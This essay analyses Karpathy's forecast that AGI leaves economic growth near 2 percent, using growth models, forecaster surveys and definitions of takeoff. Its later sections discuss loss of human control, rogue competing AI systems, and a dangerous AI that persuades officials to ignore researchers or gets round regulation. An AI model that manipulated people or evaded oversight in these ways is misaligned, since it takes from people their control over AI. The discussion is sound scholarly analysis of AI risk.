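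$$g_y = \frac{g_A}{1-\alpha}.$$

New ideas raise output, people invest part of the extra output in more machines, and the machines raise output again. The larger the share of tasks that machines do, α, the more each round adds. Suppose ideas alone improve efficiency by 1.33 percent a year. Output per worker then grows by 2 percent a year if machines do a third of the tasks, 4 percent if they do two thirds, and about 13 percent if they do nine tenths, although ideas arrive no faster.

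When machines do everything, labour drops out and output is simply AK. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, the economy grows at

$$g = sA - \delta.$$

If an economy invests 20 percent of its output, loses 5 percent of its capital a year and has capital worth two and a half years of output, A is 0.4 and the economy grows by 3 percent a year. If its machines become twice as productive, it grows by 11 percent, and if their productivity doubles again, by 27 percent. In an economy that still needs workers, doubling A makes people richer, but growth then returns to its old rate because the number of workers hasn't changed. Here growth stays at the higher rate because machines do the work and the economy can build more of them.

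If machines also do the research, A rises faster as their number grows. This is Kremer's loop again, but without parents choosing to have fewer children. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu examined whether AI could make growth about ten times faster. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Erdil and Besiroglu gave this roughly even odds by 2100, if somebody develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They didn't put the odds higher because regulation, physical limits or difficulty controlling the AI could hold growth back.

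### Why half the tasks are not enough

Aghion and colleagues point out that growth did not rise in the twentieth century, although machines took over an enormous amount of work and Zeira's formula implies that it should have. They think the formula overstates how easily one kind of work can replace another. A hospital with unlimited scans, for example, still needs nurses. They adapted an idea from the economist William Baumol, who noticed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity tend to shrink as a share of the economy. Their products become cheap, people spend the savings elsewhere, and growth comes to depend on work that is essential but hard to improve.

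Economists call such tasks weak links. They represent them with a different production function, in which X_i is the amount of task i and α_i its importance:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i \alpha_i X_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Zeira's formula is the case where σ is 1. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays finite even with an infinite amount of one task.

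Consider a building firm with 100 employees, half of whom draw plans while the other half build. Let both jobs be equally important and σ be ½. The formula then becomes

$$Y = \frac{2}{1/X_1 + 1/X_2}.$$

With 50 people on each job, output is 50. If an AI can draw unlimited plans instantly, the first fraction in the denominator falls to zero and output rises to 100, so infinite productivity in half of the work only doubles the firm's output. If the 50 planners then learn to build, output reaches 200, four times the starting level, and further improvements in drawing plans cannot raise it.

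Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this to the whole economy. If AI makes tasks that account for a share s of all costs infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so with σ at ½, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. They also suppose that AI takes over all cognitive work, which they put at half of what workers earn and a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, GDP would then rise by just under 20 percent. At ½ it would rise by 50 percent, and at ¾ it would more than triple. The result depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only roughly.

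A comparison in the journal version of *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) supports a low value. A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive.

However, the 20 percent figure assumes that the cognitive workers whose jobs AI takes add nothing anywhere else. If they move to the remaining jobs and do them as well as the people already there, and if investment keeps pace, the exponent in the formula becomes 1/(1 − σ), and s becomes the share of human work that machines take over. Automating half of that work then raises output 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3. Even if σ were zero, so that no task could make up for any other, output would double, because twice as many people would be doing the remaining work.

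### The speed of automation decides the growth rate

A 2.7-fold rise is still bounded, as the weak-link argument implies. But the dispute is about the growth rate, which depends on how many years the rise takes. The table uses the same formula, with σ at 0.3, to show annual percentage growth from automation alone.

| Human work that machines take over | Total rise in output | Over 10 years | Over 20 years | Over 40 years |
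|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.5% | 1.4-fold | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 10.4 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 27-fold | 38.9 | 17.9 | 8.6 |

These figures are generous, since new machines take years to build, many people could not change jobs so easily, and some would stop working altogether.

History fits the table's middle row. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The human share fell from 67 to 19 percent, halving about every 40 years. At that pace the table gives growth of 2.5 percent a year, close to the actual American rate. The machine shares come from asking ChatGPT's Deep Research, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic", so the close match is partly luck.

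The best economic case for what Karpathy told Patel is that continued automation can sustain growth without speeding it up. Aghion and colleagues show that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, growth stays constant, even as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks towards zero. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if automation had stopped in 1950, the US would have lost 87 percent of the efficiency growth that followed. On this view, the economy may need AI just to keep growing at 2 percent over the next few decades.

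The top row shows what Karpathy's numbers imply. He guesses that work people could do from home makes up 10 to 20 percent of GDP. The midpoint, 15 percent, is about 22.5 percent of everything workers earn. If AI took over all of that work across 20 years, automation would add 1.8 percent a year, which is ordinary growth. If cognitive work is instead half of what workers earn, as Jones and Tonetti assume, automating it over the same 20 years would add 5 percent a year. His forecast therefore depends heavily on his low guess for remote work and on automation not spreading to physical work. If robots take over physical work soon afterwards, the bottom row applies.

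### When the last links go

Jones and Tonetti also let the pace of automation change over time. In their model, automation produces more ideas, which in turn produce more automation. They simulated one future in which machines improve as fast as they have across American business since 1950, and another in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

The first future is very close to Karpathy's. Growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 percent richer than they would have been without the acceleration. In the second, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless there are tasks that only people can ever do, perhaps running a kindergarten or caring for a patient with dementia. If such tasks exist, growth eventually falls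 to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti set that rate at half a percent a year, so weak links could eventually make growth slower than it is today.

The slow future is nearer to the fast one than it looks. Whether growth runs away in the model depends on a single number that measures how strongly ideas, machines and output feed each other:

$$\Phi = \frac{\lambda}{1-\phi}\left(\theta_\ell + \frac{s_K}{1-s_K}\,\theta_k\right).$$

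The first fraction covers how research effort turns into ideas. θ_ℓ and θ_k measure how much ideas improve workers and machines, and s_K is the share of income that goes to capital. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. Φ is 2.06 for the computer industry and 0.95 for business as a whole. If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With a Φ of 0.95 and a population that grows by 1 percent a year, growth settles at 19 percent a year. This model supports Karpathy better than the others do for the rest of this century, but its long-run result contradicts him. The same formula gives zero growth with a constant population, so the 19 percent should not be taken as a prediction.

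The simulations are also provisional. An earlier draft by Jones and Tonetti had people 19 percent richer in 2060, rather than 13 percent. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), which responds to a talk by Jones, reports 13 percent growth by 2040 in the fastest case, compared with just under 10 percent in the March version. The post itself predicts at least 30 percent by then, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

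Jones calls an acceleration beyond 2 percent growth "distinctly possible". In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), he argues that machines must first take over the vast majority of the weak links, which delays the large gains. McDowell (2026) reports that one of Jones's scenarios is called business as usual. In it, AI supplies enough innovation to keep growth steady until the next big invention arrives.

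In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus listed statistical signs of a coming acceleration in growth. If computers were becoming able to replace everything else, the signs would include accelerating productivity growth and a rising share of income for owners of capital. Most of the signs were missing, and he concluded that no singularity was near. One may have appeared since. Capital's share of income in American business, which Jones and Tonetti put at 33 percent in 2000, was 42 percent in 2023, though other things can also raise it, such as large firms that face little competition.

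### Karpathy's replies to Patel

Karpathy answered the point about labour by saying that computing was labour too. Computers took over calculation and record-keeping that people were once paid to do, and self-driving cars are doing the same with driving, yet he considered it all "business as usual". Jones and Tonetti's history supports him. Machines have replaced workers for generations, and this produced most of the growth in efficiency.

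But the reply holds only while displaced workers can find other work. A clerk who lost her job to a computer could take one that computers couldn't do, so people remained the scarce input and limited how fast the economy could grow. An AGI in Karpathy's sense could do that job too, so the number of people would no longer set the limit. Patel added that such a machine could also produce the next self-driving car and the next internet, which no earlier computer did by itself.

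Karpathy also replied that people who expect an explosion imagine "God in a box", a complete and flexible mind suddenly available for every problem. He expected AI to manage some things, fail at others and spread gradually. This describes AI well so far, and the march of nines suggests it will hold for a while. But gradual spread doesn't mean the growth rate will stay the same. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth takes all of the 2030s to climb from about 6 to nearly 10 percent, and explodes only later. Britain's growth didn't jump between 1760 and 1831 either. thezvi makes the same objection, that a gradual transition with a few extra years for adoption "ends up in the same place".

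Karpathy and Patel came closest to agreeing when Karpathy restated Patel's view as an "overhang", in which much worthwhile thinking goes undone because there aren't enough people to do it, and AI might fill the gap once it is good enough. Patel said that was right. Karpathy compared it to finding a new energy source, and thezvi replied that a cheap and plentiful energy source would disturb the growth trend even if AI contributed nothing else.

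Patel mentioned Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by more than 10 percent a year for decades. They show that people can reorganise a city's economy at that speed, and that a large supply of capable workers attracts investment. But as he acknowledged, these places were catching up. They could buy machines and copy methods that richer countries had already developed, whereas a world of AI workers would have to invent its own. Unless AI also speeds up invention, the comparison supports a long burst of investment more than permanent growth of 20 percent.

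### What economists and forecasters expect

Estimates for the next few years are mostly small. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would profitably take over about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut their cost by about 14.4 percent. Multiplying the two gives a total efficiency gain of 0.66 percent, or 0.07 points a year. He based this on the models and studies of the time, so it has little bearing on an agent that can do any desk job. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned his inputs and got about 0.7 points a year with the same kind of calculation. That is ten times his estimate, but it would only raise growth from 2 percent to 2.7.

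Karger and colleagues ran the most detailed survey so far, between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three scenarios for how capable AI might be by 2030 and asked for growth forecasts, both overall and for each scenario. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms any freelance software engineer, shortens research projects from years to months or days, and can assist in any home or factory through robots. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person. The table gives median forecasts of annual GDP growth over the five years ending at each date.

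| Group | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, rapid AI | Middle 80% range, 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

When economists assume AI as strong as Karpathy expects, they forecast faster growth than he does. He combined about 2 percent growth with AGI in about ten years, which would leave AGI some 15 years to spread by 2050. The economists' overall forecasts seem to support him, but they gave the rapid scenario only a 14 percent chance. Those overall forecasts are still somewhat above official projections, which have growth falling to 1.7 percent in the long run as the population ages.

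The economists don't expect anything like Patel's 20 percent. Their 3.5 percent is about what the weak-link formula gives if machines take over half of human work in 20 years and no task can make up for any other. That is cautious for a world in which AI beats people at most tasks by 2030, and it makes sense only if law, habit or the remaining human tasks hold back adoption for decades. The respondents did mention slow adoption, and Karger and colleagues had reminded them that regulation might delay it.

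The forecasts also varied widely around the medians. Some experts forecast growth well above 10 percent, where the researchers capped answers when pooling them. Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how soon it would arrive. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the same disagreement largely to weak links, which economists treat as a serious limit on growth. The sample was small, with 69 economists and 52 AI experts left from nearly 4,900 invitations. No group of forecasters has a track record on an event that has happened at most once since the invention of farming.

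## How the view differs from denying a takeoff

Karpathy expects AI to have large effects, even though he forecasts growth of 2 percent. In the interview with Patel, he described machines taking over digital work and later physical work, in a society that people gradually stop understanding and controlling. He didn't expect the growth rate to change along the way.

### Four things "no takeoff" can mean

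People who say there will be no takeoff may be making any of four claims:

- AI will never match people, or will stop improving once it does. Karpathy rejects this. He sees superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond any person, as an extrapolation of automation, and he called people's attempt to keep up with it "a losing game" in the long term.
- AI will not help to build its successors. He rejects this too, since he thinks software has been doing that for decades.
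- AI will not arrive in a sudden jump. He agrees, and accused Patel of expecting "geniuses in data centers" to appear all at once.
- The pace of change will not rise. He agrees with this as well, at least for the economy.

His view of the pace of AI research is less clear, but he expected future advances to resemble past ones. thezvi suggests this may be the fundamental disagreement, and found it "rather crazy" to expect the ten years after 2025 to resemble the ten before, when spending had grown so much and AI was already speeding up AI research. METR's time horizons support that criticism so far, since they have recently been doubling faster than before.

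Karpathy often defended a constant growth rate by arguing against a sudden jump, but growth can speed up a great deal without one. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where every millimetre of the slope is close in height to the next but the descent is still terrifying. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the essay discusses, predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. That change is gradual, but a company that takes five years to reorganise would still be too slow to keep up with it.

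### What counts as a takeoff

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic account of an intelligence explosion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one. In the passage Gizmodo quotes, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion and that it would leave people far behind.

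The explosion has not been going on for centuries by Good's definition, because no compiler or search engine ever became better at design than its designers. But Karpathy expects a machine like the one Good described, and he expects it to leave people behind. Good's argument also doesn't specify how fast the explosion would be, which depends on how strong the feedback is.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between the first human-level machine and the first superintelligence. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) lists his categories as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). According to *Superintelligence 6*, notes on the relevant chapter, Bostrom also marked a "crossover", after which the AI itself drives most further improvement.

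Karpathy gave Patel no date for superintelligence, but he said that people would lose the race on a longer timescale than most of the industry thinks about. That suggests decades after AGI, which is a slow takeoff in Bostrom's terms.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on output instead. In a slow takeoff, the world economy completes a doubling within four years before it begins its first doubling within one year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be very quick. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, reports that Christiano once compared it to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster.

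An economy that doubles in T years grows by 2^(1/T) − 1 a year. The table compares Christiano's two thresholds with the forecasts in this debate.

| Growth a year | Time to double | Who uses the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | Karpathy, as his forecast |
| 3.5% | 20 years | Economists, as their median for 2050 if AI becomes very capable by 2030 |
| 19% | 4 years | Christiano, for the doubling that gives warning |
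| 20% | 3.8 years | Patel, for a world with AGI |
| 100% | 1 year | Christiano, for the doubling that follows |

If growth stays at 2 percent, neither of Christiano's doublings happens. By Christiano's test, then, Karpathy forecasts no takeoff, though he speaks of an explosion. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues don't forecast one either, but Patel's 20 percent growth would be just enough for the first doubling.

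A smooth curve can still meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. Suppose the growth rate starts at 2 percent a year and doubles every ten years. After one year it is about 2.14 percent, a rise too small to notice. Yet the economy completes its first four-year doubling around year 33, before its first one-year doubling begins around year 51.

AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for sudden jumps in growth. It counted a jump as sudden if output doubled over some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. It found one apparent case between 4000 and 3000 BC and another likely one in the six thousand years before that, around the beginning of farming, though the records for both periods are very poor. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify, because growth rose through intermediate rates. So by this test Karpathy is right that a sudden jump would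 have little precedent.

### Disagreements about words and about the world

Some of the argument over Karpathy's view is about what words mean. No measurement could settle whether the last few centuries count as an intelligence explosion, whether superintelligence is "automation", or whether ten years is a long time to wait for AGI.

Karpathy's constant growth rate is a factual claim. If output is growing by 10 percent a year in 2045, he was wrong, whatever he calls the process. It is also a factual question whether research progress speeds up once AI does most of the work that human researchers do now. People can also disagree about how long it will take to go from AGI to superintelligence, and whether anyone will still be in charge by then.

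These questions can have different answers. A commenter discussing Eli Dourado's essay *Heretical Thoughts on AI* distinguished a slow takeoff that changes the economy from one with little economic effect. Karpathy forecasts the one with little economic effect. Readers will classify him with people who think AI is a fad if they look only at GDP, or with people who expect superintelligence if they look only at what he expects machines to do.

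### The world he expects

When Patel asked whether a civilisation with superintelligence would feel different, Karpathy said it would be "extremely foreign". Its machines would think much faster than people because they would run on clusters of computers. He thought the most likely outcome was a gradual loss of understanding and control. People would add layer upon layer of AI systems everywhere, and fewer and fewer people would know how they worked.

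Patel objected that understanding and control are different things, giving the example of the president of the United States, who has far more power than understanding. Karpathy accepted the point but said he expected people to lose both. He said that if he wrote a science fiction novel about it, many competing systems would grow more autonomous, rather than a single machine taking over. Some would go rogue, and others would fight them off. He also warned that this was too far ahead for him to know what it would look like.

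Patel pointed out that, unusually, people in this story lose control because the systems compete, not because the systems are smarter than people. Karpathy answered that many of the systems would still be tools acting for somebody. Their owners might control them while society as a whole no longer got the outcomes it wanted.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent can agree to 1,000 contracts a day, and its manager can read 50. A manager who insists on reading every contract loses business to a rival who doesn't. Each manager has a reason to stop reading, even if all of them would prefer a market in which people still checked what they signed. This can happen without any agent disobeying anyone or being smarter than its manager.

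Karpathy gave this prospect as his reason for running an education company in 2025 instead of working at an AI laboratory. His "personal big fear" was that humanity would end up on the sidelines, as in the films *WALL-E* and *Idiocracy*. He thought anyone with a perfect tutor could speak five languages and know the basics of every undergraduate subject. He also thought people who understood enough could stay involved for a transitional period and help advance technology.

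After that, Karpathy said, the role "probably goes away". People would study for the same reasons they now go to the gym, and the best might compete at knowing things as weightlifters compete at lifting. Patel pointed out that these people would not be steering anything, though an AI might still ask for their approval, and Karpathy answered "Maybe."

Karpathy was fairly hopeful about life in that world, citing aristocrats and people in ancient Greece, who had spent much of their free time developing their minds or bodies. The comparison leaves out the power that aristocrats and Greek citizens had over the people who did the work. In Karpathy's long run, people would have leisure without that control, and they would depend on systems they no longer directed even to keep their leisure.

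thezvi had "no notes" on the scenario of competing systems, and regards it as the baseline if people first solve several other problems that look close to impossible. But thezvi complained of a "missing mood", because Karpathy described a loss of human control as the likeliest outcome and offered no way to prevent it. Education is worthwhile, in thezvi's view, but very unlikely to turn that loss into a win.

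### Why flat growth is no comfort

GDP measures how much an economy produces, not who decides what to produce. Suppose the economy grows by 2 percent a year for 40 years, while the share of output produced by machines working without human direction rises from 10 percent to 90 percent. If total output starts at 100, it rises to about 221, but the part that people direct falls from 90 to about 22. An economist who looked only at the growth rate would miss this change.

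Kokotajlo argues that even people who expect growth to accelerate shouldn't treat the acceleration as an early warning. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. More capable AI would cause both that point and faster growth, but the two may require different capabilities and follow them after different delays.

To raise world output, companies have to design products, build factories and make AI cheaper than the workers it replaces. Gaining political influence might take much less. Kokotajlo gives the example of a single very smart system that costs a million dollars a day to run, which is too expensive to replace an office worker but might seem cheap to a political faction. He adds that a dangerous AI might only have to persuade those in power to keep ignoring a small group of worried researchers. He also cites a suggestion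 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, that regulation could keep AI from changing the economy until it became powerful enough to get around the rules.

He also makes a historical argument. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, less time than many companies need to build a factory. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. For many of the people they conquered, the point of no return came well before there was anything unusual in world output.

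Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive and warns against relying much on the analogy. Conquest by people with ships and guns is unlike a gradual handover to software. He also reports that Christiano remained unconvinced, partly because companies can put AI products to use much faster than earlier inventions. If so, AI could accelerate the economy months or years before anyone builds a substantially better system. The two men disagree about whether faster growth or loss of control comes first. But neither would take flat growth as proof that people are still in control, and it wouldn't be proof in Karpathy's scenario.

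A steady pace would still help governments. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an acceleration would force them to settle questions such as the rights of digital minds much faster than their institutions can work. If Karpathy is right about the pace, they will have decades for trial and error. However, the managers in the contracts example lose control gradually, not on any particular day, and a loss like that may never cause a crisis that makes governments use the time.

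### Can growth stay flat in such a world?

Steady growth changes a society enormously if it lasts long enough, and the growth rate may not reveal a complete change in who or what does the work. In 1870 about half of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2 percent do. Output per person grew by about 2 percent a year for most of that time, yet a farmer from 1870 would surely find the present extremely foreign.

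Weak links could also limit growth while machines take over digital work. A construction firm with unlimited free plans, for example, can still build only as fast as its builders work. AI might do most of the thinking in an economy limited this way, and perhaps make decisions that nobody understands, without causing a boom.

Karpathy expects machines to do the physical work too, "some amount of time later". Human builders would then no longer limit growth, so something else would have to hold it at 2 percent, such as law, a shortage of energy or materials, or a strong preference for human nurses and teachers. Karpathy named none of these to Patel as a permanent limit. His forecast therefore fits the period before machines do physical work much better than the period after.

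Karpathy said that AI would build Dyson spheres by itself. These are hypothetical structures that would collect all of a star's energy. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses. If energy use grew by 2 percent a year, it would take about 1,500 years to reach that level. At 20 percent a year, it would take about 170. Karpathy probably just wanted a vivid image, and economic output can grow faster than energy use. But anyone who expects Dyson spheres within a few centuries expects growth well above 2 percent.

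### Does he deny the premise of AGI?

thezvi considers the position indefensible, because in some places Karpathy seems to deny the premise of AGI and in others he accepts it and ignores what follows. When Karpathy described superintelligence as "just automation, roughly speaking", thezvi called this "intelligence denialism". If the thing that people automate is intelligence itself, then everything an AI ever does counts as automation, and the word no longer tells us anything. thezvi partly took the charge back on hearing about the loss of control, since somebody who denied that machines could be superintelligent would not expect that.

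The charge that Karpathy ignores what follows is stronger. Asked about a million copies of himself working in parallel, he predicted that the existing growth trend would continue. Liron Shapira, whom thezvi quotes, objects that all growth so far has happened while thinking ability stayed at the human level. The trend is therefore a poor guide to what happens when that ability changes.

Karpathy's example of self-driving cars is also weak support for his view. By thezvi's estimate, Waymo was on course to provide about 500,000 of the roughly 100 million weekly ride-hailing trips in the United States by the end of 2025, or half a percent. Almost no driving had been automated, so the example can't show how automating most driving would affect growth.

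The best reply is that Karpathy accepts AGI and denies only that it leads to high growth. Many of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed take the same position, and weak links could explain why growth stays low. Gradual arrival also helps his case, because if AI masters one kind of task after another over 30 years, Patel's billions of extra workers won't all arrive at once.

This reply works only while people still have some essential tasks to do. A system that met Karpathy's definition of AGI in full, including physical work, would leave no such tasks except those that people insist on giving to other people. So the reply is a good defence of the prediction of slow growth in the first decades after AI masters desk work, but thezvi is right about the world Karpathy eventually expects. How long growth could stay near 2 percent depends largely on how many years robots lag behind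 software.

thezvi also had a wider target. Many people reason that AGI is ten years off and will arrive gradually, so life will stay much the same and nobody need worry. thezvi is willing to accept that the arrival may be slow and gradual, but says that the comfort doesn't follow. Karpathy never drew the comforting conclusion about control, so this criticism applies to some of his audience more than to him. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, found it strange that "AGI is one decade away" had become the position against hype, since it would still be alarming. The forecaster Peter Wildeford wanted people to accept both that much current AI is slop and that it could transform the world, or end it, within 5 to 20 years.

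### Shalizi, Altman, and Narayanan and Kapoor

Before Karpathy, the statistician Cosma Shalizi had also placed the great technological break in the past. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), he wrote that the singularity, a popular name for the point at which technology changes life beyond prediction, had already happened. He identified it with the Industrial Revolution and said it was over by the end of 1918. He went through its supposed signs, including unpredictable exponential growth and the joining of people with machines, and counted each as having already occurred. He introduced the idea as a "semi-crank pet notion", so it was at least partly a joke.

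One of Shalizi's signs comes close to what Karpathy fears. In the fuller extract that The New Atlantis quotes, Shalizi lists vast and inhuman systems for processing information and controlling people, and says we already have one in the self-regulating market. No one controls a market or fully understands it, and the people and firms in it pursue their own ends, much like Karpathy's competing AIs.

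But Shalizi thinks the explosion is over, while Karpathy thinks we are in the middle of it. Shalizi's argument also depends on the Industrial Revolution having been a real break, a claim Patel made and Karpathy was suspicious of. If one such break has happened, it is harder to rule out another.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, sounds surprisingly like Karpathy. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), published four months before the interview, he wrote that the takeoff had started and that progress was one smooth curve, which looks vertical when we look forward and flat when we look back. He also expected people to get used to each new wonder quickly and much of ordinary life to go on as before. Karpathy also described an exponential that becomes vertical and a change that happens without a jump.

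Altman expected the rate of progress to rise, while Karpathy expected it to stay the same. Altman thought AI would speed up research so much that scientists might do a decade's work in a year, and he imagined robots that build more robots and data centres that help to build more data centres. The two differ less on dates. In an earlier essay, from September 2024, Altman had written that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days", which thezvi reads as about ten years. thezvi complains that Altman treated ten years as very little time, while people who quote Karpathy treat it as plenty.

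*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, agrees with Karpathy about adoption. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguishes inventing better models from building products, which is slower, and changing how organisations operate, which is slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous. thezvi used the title to label Karpathy's answer about superintelligence.

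The label "normal technology" fits Karpathy's economic forecast but little else in his view. Narayanan and Kapoor don't find superintelligence a useful idea. They argue that people with good tools can stay competitive with AI at tasks such as forecasting and persuasion, and that more and more human work will consist of directing and checking machines. They think firms and governments can keep control by designing systems well and limiting what those systems may do. Karpathy also expected people to supervise AI, but only for a time. If he is right about what comes afterwards, AI will stop being a normal technology in their sense, even if economic growth stays at 2 percent.
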